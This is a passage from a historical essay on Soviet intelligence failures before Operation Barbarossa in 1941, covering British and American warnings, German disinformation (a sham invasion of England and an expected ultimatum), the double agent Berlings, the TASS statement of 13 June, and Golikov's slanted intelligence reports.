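The British were also slow to believe that Germany would invade. Churchill's memoir quotes or summarises the estimates of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which combined army, navy and air force intelligence, and one by the Chiefs of Staff, who commanded the three services.

| Date in 1941 | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Joint Intelligence Committee | Germany expects to fight Russia some day, but is unlikely to open another major front yet |
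| 23 May | Joint Intelligence Committee | Rumours of an attack have died down, and a new German-Soviet agreement is likely |
| 31 May | Chiefs of Staff | Germany will probably demand concessions, and will march if the Russians refuse |
| 5 June | Joint Intelligence Committee | More is at stake than an economic agreement, but war and a deal are both possible |
| 10 June | Joint Intelligence Committee | The second half of June will bring one or the other |
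| 12 June | Joint Intelligence Committee | Hitler has decided to attack |

The committee's reasons in April and May were close to Stalin's. It thought Germany's main aim in 1941 was still to defeat Britain. It also thought Germany needed Soviet supplies for a long war and would prefer to get them by agreement, using the troops in Poland as a threat. Churchill himself had found the idea of a German-Soviet war "too good to be true" until late March, partly because the air raids on Britain continued and he saw no sign of German forces leaving the Channel coast.

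These analysts had Enigma decrypts and no dictator to fear, yet for most of the spring they expected Germany to pressure the Soviet Union rather than invade. Stalin's belief that Germany would issue an ultimatum first, which German rumours also encouraged, was therefore an ordinary mistake in April. By June it was much harder to excuse. The committee took only twenty days to switch from expecting an agreement to expecting an attack, because the German build-up kept growing, and Soviet intelligence could see the same build-up from much closer.

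Gorodetsky writes that Maisky, who had excellent contacts, knew that officials in London expected a German-Soviet bargain, and that the government hardly tried to hide it. So when Churchill's message arrived, a well-informed reader in Moscow had reason to suspect bad faith, because the prime minister seemed to be warning of a danger that his own advisers did not believe in. In fact, Churchill had asked to see the raw reports and had reached a different view from the committee.

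### The briefings in June

Early in June the Foreign Office called Cripps home for consultations. Before leaving with his wife, he told Vyshinsky, again without authority, that he might not come back. London newspapers speculated widely about a German-Soviet war. On 13 June Molotov gave the German ambassador a statement for TASS, the Soviet news agency, and Soviet papers printed it the next day. The statement named Cripps and dismissed the rumours of war as clumsy propaganda.

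Maisky had been complaining that the Foreign Office was behind the newspaper stories, and Gorodetsky found that officials there had briefed the press without telling Cripps and possibly without telling Eden. The stories continued after the TASS statement. *Pressure on Soviet*, a New Zealand newspaper item of June 1941 on Papers Past, repeats a *Daily Express* claim that Germany was demanding huge supplies of Soviet oil and wheat under German supervision. Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote in his diary that he hoped the Russians would sign nothing, because he would love to see Germany use up its strength there.

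On 13 June Eden gave Maisky a general warning about the German troop concentrations. Maisky replied that the British were exaggerating them and that he did not believe Germany would attack. Late on 15 June Churchill agreed to release details from the decrypts, and the next day Cadogan read Maisky a precise list of German units and movements. The list shook Maisky, largely because his reports to Moscow had been so reassuring, and he hurried to cable a correction.

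In his memoirs Maisky moved this meeting to 10 June, which made it look as if he had foreseen the invasion and Stalin had ignored him in the TASS statement. Gorodetsky calls this a brazen lie. Gorodetsky himself dates the meeting to 15 June in one place, but his account of Churchill's decision on the Sunday fits only the 16th. On 18 June Cripps lunched with Maisky and found him much less sure that there would be no war. On 21 June Cripps gave him the gist of the latest decrypts about what to expect the next day.

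Gorodetsky thinks the correction had some effect in Moscow. On the evening of 16 June Soviet officials played down the TASS statement to a British diplomat, and on 18 and 19 June the armed forces received orders to take limited precautions. Other warnings were arriving in the same week, so it's hard to know how much Maisky's cable contributed. But the episode suggests that detailed information could still influence Stalin a little, even when it came from London.

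### The American warning

Sumner Welles, the US under-secretary of state, also warned Konstantin Umansky, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, but the date is uncertain. According to a *Memorandum of Conversation* from early July 1941, Welles reminded Umansky that he had told him in January of authentic reports that Germany would attack, probably in early summer. But in a *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State* dated 20 March, Welles (1941) wrote that Umansky had asked him that day to confirm what he had heard "in our last interview", and that he had confirmed it.

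The two men certainly met after January. The Gisborne Herald's *Washington Talks* (1941) reports that they conferred at the end of February, officially about trade restrictions and other matters. Unless Welles gave the warning twice, he probably gave it then or in early March, and in July misremembered the month.

The United States was neutral, but it was arming Britain, so Stalin could suspect its motives too. However, not all of its information came from London. On 31 March Australia's minister in Washington, R. G. Casey, cabled home that Welles had shown him a telegram about a secret meeting between Hitler and Prince Paul, the regent of Yugoslavia. According to the telegram, Hitler had told the prince, while pressing him to join his alliance, that Germany would attack Russia in June or July. Welles could not vouch for the story, but it fitted what he had heard elsewhere.

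American diplomats also had doubts. According to a telegram in the State Department's files, apparently from the Berlin embassy, many people who repeated the rumour of war thought German officials might have planted it to pressure Moscow. This suspicion was reasonable, and more plausible than a British plot when the rumour came from Berlin.

### How much a source with a motive can tell

If Britain would have warned Stalin whether or not Germany was about to attack, its warning was weak evidence of an attack, and Stalin was right to give Churchill's unsupported word little weight.

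That is no reason to lower the estimated probability of an attack, though. A British warning would be evidence against an attack only if Britain were more likely to send one when no attack was coming. Britain also had a reason to send one if Germany was going to invade anyway. The invasion would give Britain an ally without any effort, but Britain would want the Red Army to be ready, because a quick Soviet defeat would let Hitler turn back to the west with the resources of half a continent.

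A source with a stake in the outcome can also be useful when it supplies facts that someone else can check. Churchill had told Stalin that three Panzer divisions started for southern Poland after 20 March and then turned back. Soviet intelligence could have looked for witnesses along the railways, whose reports would have been evidence independent of Churchill's word. The list that Cadogan read out in June contained many more claims to check.

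Above all, Britain's motives were no reason to doubt evidence that came from other sources. On 22 April, about when Stalin received Churchill's message, the Soviet government complained to Berlin that German aircraft had crossed the Soviet border eighty times between 27 March and 18 April. Soviet observers had counted these flights, which were the kind of reconnaissance an army carries out before it invades.

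Britain wanted a Soviet-German war, so Stalin was right to treat its warnings as weak evidence. But he then took them to be false, and came to suspect anyone else who told him the same thing. When Admiral Kuznetsov, the navy commissar, asked on the night of 13 June to put the fleet on alert, he found that Stalin did not rule out an invasion but was obsessed with the idea that Britain was trying to drag him into war. A Soviet historian cited by Gorodetsky claims that Friedrich von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow, revealed the date of the attack a week in advance, and that Stalin scoffed to the Politburo that disinformation had now reached the level of ambassadors. The story may be embellished. If it is true, Stalin had stopped asking what a source stood to gain, since Schulenburg was risking his life to prevent the war that Britain supposedly wanted.

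Suspicion of Britain continued even after the invasion began. On 22 June Maisky asked Eden whether Britain would go on fighting, because he was sure Hitler would now offer peace in the west. Maxim Litvinov, a former foreign commissar, recalled in Washington some months later that everyone had believed the British fleet was steaming across the North Sea to help Hitler attack Leningrad.

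## German disinformation about an invasion of Britain and an ultimatum to Moscow

By blaming Britain, Stalin could dismiss the people who warned him, but he still had to explain the German army gathering on his border. The Germans gave him two explanations other than an attack on the Soviet Union. One was that the troops were a decoy to distract from a landing in Britain. The other was that Germany would issue an ultimatum, and the troops were there to frighten him into concessions. The German high command put most of its effort into the story about Britain, but the ultimatum story probably did more damage, because every true report of German strength seemed to confirm it.

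### The sham invasion of Britain

In September 1940, three months before Hitler signed the Barbarossa directive, the Germans were already preparing an explanation for the presence of their troops in the east. Alfred Jodl, the high command's chief of operations, told the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, what to let the Russians find out. His order is in the Nuremberg trial record, which The Holocaust History Project reproduces. Jodl wanted the Russians to notice strong German forces in Poland and conclude that Germany could protect its interests, especially in the Balkans, "against Russian seizure". He also told the Abwehr to hide the total number of troops.

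On 3 February 1941 Hitler went over the plan to invade the Soviet Union with his commanders. Prosecutors at Nuremberg read out a summary of the meeting, which is also on The Holocaust History Project's site. The commanders were to pass off the troop build-up for Barbarossa "as a feint for Sea Lion", the shelved invasion of England, and for the coming attack on Greece. This was a double bluff, since it presented real preparations for war as fake ones.

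Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the high command, set out the method in guidelines of 15 February. Until about the middle of April, officers were to keep foreign observers uncertain. After that, when the deployment would be obvious, they were to describe it as the greatest deception operation in the history of war, meant to hide the final preparations against England. Keitel wanted the German troops to believe this too, presumably because their gossip would reach foreign agents. The army was to hand out maps of England and assign English-language interpreters to its units.

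The sham preparations were code-named Shark, for a landing from France, and Harpoon, for one from Norway. Ziemke, in *Stalin Deceived*, gives their pretended starting date as 1 August. He calls the campaign a "smorgasbord of disinformation" that offered observers several wrong conclusions. They might decide that Hitler had not yet chosen between England and the Soviet Union, or that he had chosen England and the eastern troops were a decoy, a guard for his rear, or a means of forcing economic and political demands on Moscow first. A Soviet analyst who rejected one of these explanations could adopt another and still not expect a German attack.

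Keitel issued a second set of instructions for the deception on 12 May. The final phase was to start on 22 May, when the railways would switch to their fullest timetable and the last divisions, including most of the tanks, would begin moving east. Officers were to describe the coming airborne attack on Crete as a dress rehearsal for the landing in England. German paratroopers dropped on the island on 20 May and took it in under two weeks, which made the claim somewhat plausible on its face. But they lost so many men that Hitler never again ordered an airborne assault on that scale.

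Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, planned a deception of his own with Hitler's approval. On 13 June the Nazi Party newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, carried an article under his name that used the capture of Crete to hint that England would be invaded next. The police seized the edition, but only after foreign correspondents had obtained copies. This made it look as if Goebbels had carelessly given away a secret and the authorities were trying to suppress it. He let rumours spread that he was in disgrace, and wrote with delight in his diary about the stir he had caused.

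Soviet military intelligence believed that a very large German force was still facing west, though few people in Moscow can have been certain that Germany would land in England that summer. In June, Soviet intelligence estimated that Germany had about 285 divisions, with 120 to 122 in the east, at least as many facing Britain and the rest in reserve, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. That put 42 or 43 per cent of the army in the east, when the real share was about three quarters.

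The estimate was wrong mainly because military intelligence overcounted Germany's divisions as a whole. If the 148 divisions in the east were three quarters of the field army, the whole army had about 200, so it had counted more than 80 that did not exist. The Germans did not have to hide their eastern army, because military intelligence wrongly believed they had another of the same size in the west. It had made similar mistakes before. Meltyukhov shows that at the end of 1938 it put the number of German tanks at 7,300, more than twice the number Germany had eight months later, and then based its later estimates on the inflated figures.

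### The expected demands

The ultimatum story was plausible because Hitler had gained Austria, the Sudetenland and the port of Memel by threatening war. Stalin had done something similar in the autumn of 1939, when he made territorial demands on Finland and negotiated for weeks before attacking. Stalin was also supplying Germany with grain and oil, and it was easy to imagine Hitler wanting more of both on better terms.

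German officials encouraged the idea that an ultimatum was coming. According to Weapons and Warfare, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, told notoriously indiscreet British contacts that he had drawn up the list of demands himself. Goebbels's staff spread a rumour that Hitler would ask for a 99-year lease on Ukraine. It is less clear how much of this the high command had planned. Ziemke includes the idea of demands among the conclusions the high command wanted observers to draw from February onwards, but Keitel's guidelines concentrated on England. Diplomats and journalists were also guessing at German intentions and repeating one another's guesses, so some of the rumours that reached Moscow were probably honest mistakes.

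The story about invading England became harder to believe as more troops went east, since an army preparing to cross the Channel would not need most of its tanks in Poland. The build-up did not undermine the ultimatum story, because Germany would need a large, visible force to back up a threat as well as to invade. The ultimatum story also suggested that there might be talks first, so Stalin could accept that the build-up was real and still think he had time.

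A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates this. Suppose a Soviet analyst in early May gives a 20 per cent chance to an attack without warning, 50 per cent to an ultimatum and 30 per cent to the troops being a decoy for an invasion of England. Then two independent reports arrive of more German divisions on the border. The analyst thinks each report had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if Germany planned an attack or an ultimatum, but only 30 per cent if the troops were a decoy. Multiplying each starting figure by the chances of both reports, and rescaling the results to add up to 100, gives the middle column below.

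| German plan | At the start | After two reports of a build-up | After three more weeks without demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without warning | 20% | 27% | 52% |
| Ultimatum first | 50% | 68% | 39% |
| Decoy for England | 30% | 5% | 9% |

The reports almost rule out the decoy explanation, but most of the probability it loses goes to the ultimatum. Further reports of the same kind would never raise the chance of an attack above 29 per cent, because they would be equally likely whether Germany was planning an attack or an ultimatum. Stalin could therefore have received a hundred accurate reports of German divisions in Poland and still reasonably have expected an ultimatum.

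To tell an attack from an ultimatum, Stalin needed evidence that was more likely under one than the other. Each week that passed without German demands was evidence for an attack. The last column assumes that if Germany was planning to make demands, it had a one in three chance of making them in any given week. After three weeks without demands, an attack is more likely than not.

German secrecy was further evidence against the ultimatum story. A government that wants to extract concessions by threat has to tell the other side what it demands and what will happen if it is refused. The Germans were hiding the size of their force and playing down its purpose, and they had demanded nothing. This was not conclusive, since a government may prefer to build up its strength quietly before making demands. But the story should have become steadily less convincing in June, as the preparations neared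 completion.

Stalin kept Soviet troops out of their firing positions because he feared that readying them would provoke the Germans and might destroy the chance of a settlement, which he believed was still on offer. His expectation of an ultimatum did not justify this on its own, since a ready army would have strengthened his bargaining position if Hitler wanted to negotiate.

Kokoshin (2016), in *The German Blitzkrieg Against the USSR, 1941*, argues that Stalin did not fully account for how ideological Hitler's thinking was. Hitler wanted to destroy the Soviet state and settle Germans on its land, so no concession Stalin could survive would have satisfied him. The basic flaw in the ultimatum story was that it presented Hitler as a hard bargainer who wanted grain, oil and perhaps a lease.

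### Berlings, the trusted double agent

Stalin heard the ultimatum story through newspapers and diplomatic gossip, and the Germans also sent it through one of his own agents, Orests Berlings, a Latvian journalist who had worked in Berlin as a newspaper correspondent. Amayak Kobulov, the head of the Soviet state security station in Berlin, recruited Berlings in August 1940, just after the Soviet Union annexed Latvia, and gave him the code name "Litseist", roughly "the grammar-school boy". Kobulov had almost no experience of foreign intelligence, but his brother was one of the closest associates of Lavrenty Beria, the security chief.

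Berlings was working for the Germans. His controller was Rudolf Likus, an SS officer on the staff of Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister. Likus and his colleagues prepared what Berlings was to tell Kobulov, and Ribbentrop approved it. Siegfried Müller, a Gestapo officer whom the Soviets captured, described the operation to his interrogators in 1947 and claimed that Hitler took a personal interest in the material. As a prisoner, Müller had reason to tell his interrogators what they wanted to hear, but German foreign ministry files also contain Likus's reports on Berlings.

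Kobulov considered Berlings reliable, and Moscow passed some of his information to Stalin and Molotov. In late May 1941 Berlings reported that war between Germany and the Soviet Union was unlikely. He said the troops on the border were there to show that Germany would act if it had to, and that Hitler hoped they would make Stalin more accommodating and, above all, get him to send more goods, especially oil. Berlings put the number of German divisions at 160 to 200, which was closer to the truth than military intelligence's figure. The Germans could let him give an alarming number because his explanation made the troops look like a way to pressure Stalin rather than an invasion force.

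Berlings also reported back to Likus what Kobulov and other Soviet officials in Berlin had asked him and what they seemed to think. Ribbentrop's staff could therefore see which ideas Moscow found convincing and give Berlings more like them.

In a 2014 Russian article, Kokoshin writes that both the Abwehr and Ribbentrop's bureau aimed disinformation at the Soviet leadership and greatly increased their efforts from the end of 1940. Berlings was one channel among several. It's hard to know how much he changed Stalin's mind, because he mostly confirmed what Stalin already believed. But he made the ultimatum story look like secret intelligence from inside Germany. Kobulov, the station chief, vouched for this false story while his station was also sending Moscow reports from genuine agents in German ministries about preparations for an attack.

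### The two letters from Hitler

Hitler may also have deceived Stalin directly. David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* reprints two secret letters from Hitler to Stalin, dated 31 December 1940 and 14 May 1941, which Murphy had found in Russian publications. As Steury summarises them, Hitler wrote that he was moving troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal his preparations for invading Britain, and he gave his word of honour as head of state that Germany would not attack the Soviet Union.

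In the May letter, Hitler supposedly told Stalin that he would begin moving the troops from the Soviet border to the west in about the third week of June. He warned that some of his generals might stage an incident to start a war and so save Britain, and asked Stalin not to respond if they did. If Stalin believed this, much of his behaviour that spring makes sense. He would have expected German troop trains in June, feared rogue generals more than Hitler, and told his own army not to fire back.

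The main support for the letters comes from Zhukov. He told the writer Konstantin Simonov in the 1960s that early in 1941 Stalin had mentioned writing to Hitler about the German troops in Poland. By Zhukov's account, Hitler replied confidentially, citing British bombing as the reason for the troops and giving his word as head of state. Steury finds the letters hard to dismiss out of hand. They also fit the rest of the German deception, which included both the England story and the British bombers.

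However, nobody has produced the German originals, and the letters supposedly belonged to a longer correspondence that has not survived. Zhukov's account is weaker support than it seems, because a forger could have used Simonov's notes, which appeared in print in the 1980s, before Murphy published the letters in English. The May letter also fits remarkably well with what historians most want to explain, and a forger who knew that Germany had attacked on 22 June and that Stalin had forbidden his troops to respond to provocations would have written something very like it.

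Zhukov's recollection makes it fairly likely that Hitler sent some private assurance, but the authenticity of the surviving texts, especially the May letter, remains unproven. Murphy relied on them to explain why Stalin held out against the warnings for so long. HistoryNet's reviewer thought Murphy's brief discussion of them raised more questions than it answered, and suspected that Murphy would have reached the same verdict on Stalin without them.

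Steury writes that, if the letters are genuine, they deepen the paradox that Stalin trusted nobody but Hitler. The paradox may be smaller than it looks, because Stalin could expect an ultimatum without thinking Hitler was honest. He only had to think that Hitler would rather get oil for free than fight an expensive war.

### The TASS statement and the German silence

If Hitler wanted concessions, Stalin had good reason to start talks. Meltyukhov, drawing on the Russian historian Oleg Vishlev's research in the German archives, describes a Soviet campaign to start them in spring 1941. Moscow increased its deliveries to Germany in March and April. In mid-May it let Berlin know that Stalin was willing to come there to discuss joining the Tripartite Pact, the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan.

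Soviet agents also spread a story that Stalin's generals were pressing him to take a harder line while he protected the friendship with Germany. The May letter, if it is genuine, contained almost the same story about Hitler and his generals.

The Soviets mixed these offers with threats. In April they showed a German air delegation their aircraft factories. In May and June they started rumours that Soviet bombers would answer an attack by striking Berlin, perhaps with chemical or biological weapons. The threats had little effect. According to Meltyukhov, the reports Hitler received mainly did not contradict his view of the Soviet Union as a colossus with feet of clay. A year into the war, he told the Finnish leader Carl Gustaf Mannerheim that if anyone had said a country could enter a war with 35,000 tanks, he would have called them crazy. Steury quotes him as adding that he would have invaded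 anyway, so better information might not have made him easier to deter.

The most public Soviet approach was the TASS statement, which Moscow radio broadcast on the evening of 13 June. It blamed the rumours of war on hostile propaganda and directly addressed the expected ultimatum. The foreign press had reported that Germany had made territorial and economic demands, and that the two countries were negotiating a closer agreement. TASS said that Germany had made no demands, so there could have been no negotiations.

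TASS added that, according to Soviet information, Germany was keeping to the pact as faithfully as the Soviet Union was, and that the rumours that Germany intended to attack were groundless. It said the German troops arriving in the east from the Balkans had presumably come for reasons that had nothing to do with relations between the two countries, and that the Soviet Union was calling up reservists only for the usual summer training.

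Most historians read this as an invitation for Germany to respond, either by publishing a friendly denial of its own, which would have calmed things down, or by naming its terms. Stalin would have learned something from either response. The statement was reasonable as a diplomatic probe, but it also reached the Red Army. Several Soviet commanders recalled that officers near the border took it as the government's assurance that there would be no war, and relaxed.

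Berlin did not reply, and German newspapers did not print the statement. Molotov then tried to arrange a visit. According to Goebbels's diary entry for 18 June, which Weapons and Warfare quotes, the Germans put him off. Goebbels called the request naive.

On the same day Vladimir Dekanozov, the Soviet ambassador in Berlin, arrived at the German foreign ministry without an appointment. This alarmed Ernst von Weizsäcker, Ribbentrop's deputy, who had written in his diary that he worried most that Stalin might spoil the German plan with a last-minute "generous gesture". Weizsäcker laid out a map of the Near East to suggest that Germany was busy with the British there. But Dekanozov raised only a few minor matters and left.

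Weizsäcker's fear is some of the clearest evidence that the ultimatum story was false. According to the story, Germany was massing troops to extract concessions, but German officials privately dreaded that Stalin would offer some. A large enough offer might have embarrassed Hitler, but it probably would not have stopped him.

On the morning of 21 June Molotov sent Dekanozov a protest about German violations of the border. Dekanozov was to hand it to Ribbentrop in person and use the meeting to find out what Germany wanted. Ribbentrop had deliberately left Berlin. His staff told Dekanozov they would contact him when Ribbentrop returned, but did not say when that would be. Moscow telephoned several times during the day to press for results, and a duty officer at the Soviet embassy rang the German foreign ministry every half hour into the evening.

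### Whaley's thesis and the number of warnings

In his book *Codeword Barbarossa*, the American scholar Barton Whaley attributed the surprise mainly to German deception. Stine (1974), in a review with the same title, presents Whaley's account as an alternative to two older explanations. Some writers had blamed incompetent Soviet intelligence, while Khrushchev and others had blamed Stalin for refusing to listen.

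Whaley was also answering Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 study of Pearl Harbor had become the standard account of how governments miss an attack. She argued that the Americans had good signals of the Japanese attack but could not pick them out from a mass of irrelevant and conflicting information. Whaley thought that in 1941 the Germans had instead removed Stalin's uncertainty by giving him one clear but wrong explanation that fitted the evidence. On this view, the ultimatum story was the main achievement of the German campaign.

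Whaley also had broader evidence that deception works. The introduction to Davis and Grabo's *Deception*, a paper for a 1972 Pentagon seminar, summarises his study of 168 battles fought between 1914 and 1968. Deception was the main cause or an important cause in 82 per cent of the cases where an attacker achieved strategic surprise. Whaley could credit surprise to secrecy alone in only 4 of 61 cases. These figures suggest that Hitler's order to keep Barbarossa secret would not have been enough without a cover story. They do not prove that deception caused the success, because commanders who plan an elaborate deception probably also plan the rest of the attack carefully.

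The British experience supports part of Whaley's thesis, since the Joint Intelligence Committee had also expected Germany to use its troops as a threat. But the committee changed its mind by 12 June and Stalin did not, and deception alone cannot explain that difference. Ziemke's account fits Whaley's only in part, because in February the Germans were spreading several stories at once, apparently to cause confusion, and Stalin himself settled on one of them.

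Whaley counted 84 warnings, and Steury mentions a later figure of 87. These totals, often quoted to show Stalin's blindness, depend on what one counts as a warning. Steury gives two examples of reports that he thinks Murphy took too seriously. One was about German troop movements in July 1940, which may have had nothing to do with an attack. The other was about Hitler's trip to the Baltic coast in May 1941 to see the battleships *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz*.

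Meltyukhov raises the more serious objection that the editors of the Soviet collections chose reports with hindsight. He argues that they left the less reliable reports in the archives because they wanted to show that the intelligence services had done their job and Stalin was to blame. Historians have not checked the full body of reports for accuracy, and even the published selection contains errors and contradictions. Stalin was wilfully blind if he received 87 good warnings among 100 reports on German intentions, but his task was much harder if there were 1,000 such reports and many of the others predicted an ultimatum or a landing in England. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which was the case.

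Meltyukhov also points out that Soviet intelligence did much better in Britain, the United States and Japan, where its agents could obtain government documents, than in Germany, where it depended more on what people said. According to Kokoshin's Russian article, Soviet codebreakers had not broken any key of the most widely used German cipher before the invasion. Moscow often had to compare one rumour with another, without the German army radio messages that the British could use to check them.

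The objection weakens the case against Stalin less than Meltyukhov suggests. Many of the false reports came from the German deception, and Stalin knew it was under way and complained constantly about disinformation. He was right that it had contaminated his intelligence, as Weapons and Warfare points out. But he suspected only the warnings, even though Germany would have had every reason to plant reassuring reports if it were preparing to attack.

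A report that gave the wrong date for the invasion could still be useful. The forecasts Stalin received gave dates including March, 6 April, 20 April, 18 May, 25 May and 15 June, and a reader who judged the sources by their dates would have stopped trusting them well before midsummer. But Davis and Grabo, who worked on warning intelligence for the US government, argue that analysts should establish whether an enemy means to attack before they try to establish when. The forecasts agreed that Germany meant to attack, and the continuing build-up gave no reason to think the threat had passed. By 21 June only two of the forecasts could still prove right. One source had named 21 or 22 June, and a report of 16 June had given 22 to 25 June.

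## The Berlin reports and the intelligence chief who told Stalin what he wanted to hear

The telegram from Berlin forecasting a German attack between 22 and 25 June reached military intelligence at 8.35 p.m. on 16 June. Tomsinov (2025) prints it in *22 июня 1941 года* ("22 June 1941"). The informant had picked up the dates from talk in the German high command. He added that Finland and Romania were ready to attack together with Germany, and that the Germans had already prepared propaganda for the Russian regions.

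Stalin got such reports mainly through Golikov, who ran military intelligence, and Vsevolod Merkulov, who ran state security. Pavel Fitin headed the foreign intelligence branch under Merkulov. There is no sign that anyone ordered them to lie, but they had all seen Stalin get rid of people who contradicted him, and they did not all respond in the same way.

### Proskurov and his successor

Ivan Proskurov, a bomber pilot who had fought in Spain, took over military intelligence in April 1939. Before the war with Finland he inspected the Soviet front line and was scathing about the army's readiness. The war went badly, and when Stalin blamed poor intelligence at a meeting of commanders in April 1940, Proskurov refused to accept it. On 6 June 1940 he warned Stalin that Germany would start preparing to invade the Soviet Union as soon as France surrendered. Meltyukhov dates Hitler's order to prepare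 for the war to June and July 1940, so Proskurov had correctly predicted it.

Stalin dismissed Proskurov that July. Proskurov had no post until October, when he went back to the air force. Stalin ordered his arrest in April 1941, but the police did not act until 27 June, five days after the invasion. They shot him on 28 October with a large group of other officers.

According to Steury, Murphy uses the careers of Proskurov, Golikov and Fitin to show what it meant to be an intelligence officer under Stalin. Proskurov insisted on telling the truth and died, while Golikov suppressed or altered unwelcome reports and prospered. The contrast is fair, but it does not prove that Proskurov died because of his warnings. He was arrested nearly a year after his dismissal, when he was working with bombers, and most of the men who died with him had never served in intelligence.

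His death also came too late to influence what Golikov wrote in the spring of 1941, but Golikov already knew that his predecessor had argued with Stalin and lost the job. He also knew that the police had shot several earlier heads of the directorate, including Berzin, who had recruited Sorge.

Golikov had been a political commissar for most of the civil war and for eleven years after it, and had then commanded troops, but he had no experience of intelligence work. Stalin knew this, and in February 1941 he called Golikov naive in front of a party conference. According to the diary of Georgi Dimitrov, the head of the Comintern, Stalin said that a spy "ought to be like the devil, believing no one, not even himself". The advice was reasonable, but the safest way for Golikov to follow it was to disbelieve the people who warned of war.

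### The report of 20 March

A month later Golikov signed a long assessment of what his agents had learned about German plans and sent it to a wide circle of Soviet leaders. The Presidential Library's *March*, a catalogue of documents from that month, lists it as a report on how the German army might organise and carry out a war against the Soviet Union.

The body of the report contained some excellent intelligence. Golikov set out several variants of the German plan of attack. In one, which Zhukov later quoted in his memoirs, three army groups would advance on Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, as they did in June. Golikov also included a forecast that the war would begin between 15 May and 15 June. Hitler had told his commanders to finish their longer preparations by 15 May, and he attacked on 22 June, a week after the last date in the forecast.

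Golikov, however, began by writing that most reports of a possible war that spring came from British and American sources, whose aim was "without a doubt to worsen relations between the USSR and Germany". He concluded that Germany would most probably attack after it had defeated Britain or made peace with it, and that rumours and documents describing a war that spring as inevitable were disinformation spread by British or perhaps even German intelligence.

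These conclusions did not follow from the evidence, but they did not openly contradict it either. A plan to march on Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev could have been meant for 1942, after Britain's defeat, as easily as for 1941. Only the evidence about timing could settle which year was meant, and Golikov had dismissed most of it because of where it supposedly came from. He distorted the agents' reports in how he weighed them, so a colleague who checked the variants against those reports would have found them copied correctly.

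Golikov's description of the sources was also misleading. Some of the most important warnings had come from Germans in Berlin. *Stalin's Blindness*, Andrew Nagorski's review of Murphy's book in the Washington Examiner, cites a report of 29 September 1940 by an agent code-named "Ariets" ("Aryan"), which said that Hitler meant to "resolve problems in the east in the spring of next year". Vasily Tupikov, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin, vouched for the agent. The report came from Golikov's own service and had nothing to do with Britain.

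The report's contents were not as good as its admirers sometimes suggest. Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*, an article on a website for military enthusiasts, points out that only one of three variants was correct, and dismisses a fourth as fantastic. Nobody in Moscow could have known in March which to believe. But uncertainty about the route of an attack was no reason to rule out an attack that spring. Golikov could have written that he did not know whether Germany would attack before it had finished with Britain. Instead he firmly concluded that it would not, as Stalin already believed.

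A pleasing advisor can be hard to catch because he doesn't have to hide the facts. Golikov could tell Stalin about the German plan, as long as he presented it in a way that let Stalin keep believing what he already believed.

### Golikov's count of German divisions

Golikov kept reporting the German build-up. Between July 1940 and June 1941, military intelligence sent the Soviet leadership at least 95 messages about it, counting only those since declassified. By May he had reported that the number of German divisions near the border had risen from 70 to 107. But he still forecast that Germany would next move against the British, at Gibraltar, in North Africa and in the Near East.

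His estimate of 1 June followed the same pattern. In it, he credited Germany with two armies of about equal size. In *Канун войны: роковые просчеты* ("The Eve of War: Fatal Miscalculations"), Gavrilov takes the details from the defence ministry's archive and the true numbers of tank and motorised divisions from the diary of Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff.

| | Golikov's estimate, 1 June | German strength at the invasion |
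|---|---|---|
| Divisions facing the Soviet Union | 120–122 | 148 |
| Of these, tank divisions | 14 | 19 |
| Of these, motorised divisions | 13 | 14 |
| Divisions facing Britain | 122–126 | About 50 everywhere outside the east |

Gavrilov calls the eastern figure more or less correct. That seems fair, because many of the last German divisions, including most of the tanks, were still on their way on 1 June. The western figure was far too high, because Golikov placed more than twice as many divisions opposite Britain as Germany had left for all its fronts outside the east combined.

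Golikov probably did not invent the extra divisions to please Stalin, because military intelligence had been overestimating German strength since 1938, before either he or Proskurov arrived. But the error suited Stalin's theory, and Golikov went further, writing that Germany was quickly rebuilding its main force in the west for an eventual operation against the British Isles.

Military intelligence also misjudged where the Germans would strike hardest. Early in June its analysts noted that the German force in Poland needed special attention, but reports of threats further south overshadowed this. They concluded that Germany had mainly strengthened its right wing, opposite Ukraine. Stalin expected the main attack there because he thought Hitler would want Ukraine and the Caucasus for their economic value. In October 1940 he had ordered the army to plan for a thrust from Lublin to Kiev. The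 Germans made their main attack in Belarus, and the Soviet command was not sure of this until the fifth day of the war.

The generals had reasons other than flattery for focusing on the south. They thought Ukraine offered the best ground for a Soviet counter-offensive, and in September 1940 Timoshenko and the then chief of staff had proposed concentrating forces there even though they expected the main German blow further north. Gavrilov adds that the generals no doubt knew what Stalin thought. Because the whole staff shared his opinion, it is difficult to say who persuaded whom.

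Close to the border, military intelligence did much better. Gavrilov lists the signs of an imminent attack that it detected:

- bombers and other aircraft moving east;
- senior German commanders inspecting the frontier;
- the arrival of assault units with combat experience;
- stocks of equipment for crossing rivers;
- agents with portable radios, under orders to report to German troops on Soviet soil once their mission was over;
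- German officers sending their families away from the border.

Several of these were what Stalin needed to tell an attack from an ultimatum. Germany might have moved divisions to the border openly to frighten the Soviet Union, but it would have had little reason to tell its spies that they would find German troops on the other side. According to Gavrilov, Soviet intelligence officers reported that the Germans would complete their deployment by 15 June and might then strike suddenly, without making any demands.

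In its *Intelligence report No. 1 of the Intelligence Directorate of the General Staff*, dated 8 p.m. on 22 June, the directorate stated that the day's fighting had confirmed its data of 20 June on the enemy forces along the border. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim fits the other evidence that the directorate knew a great deal about the German army on the border and went wrong mainly in explaining what Germany intended to do with it.

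### Fear or honest agreement

Bar-Joseph quotes Golikov as admitting in 1965, "I distorted intelligence to please Stalin because I feared him." If he said this, it is the clearest confession any of Stalin's intelligence chiefs made.

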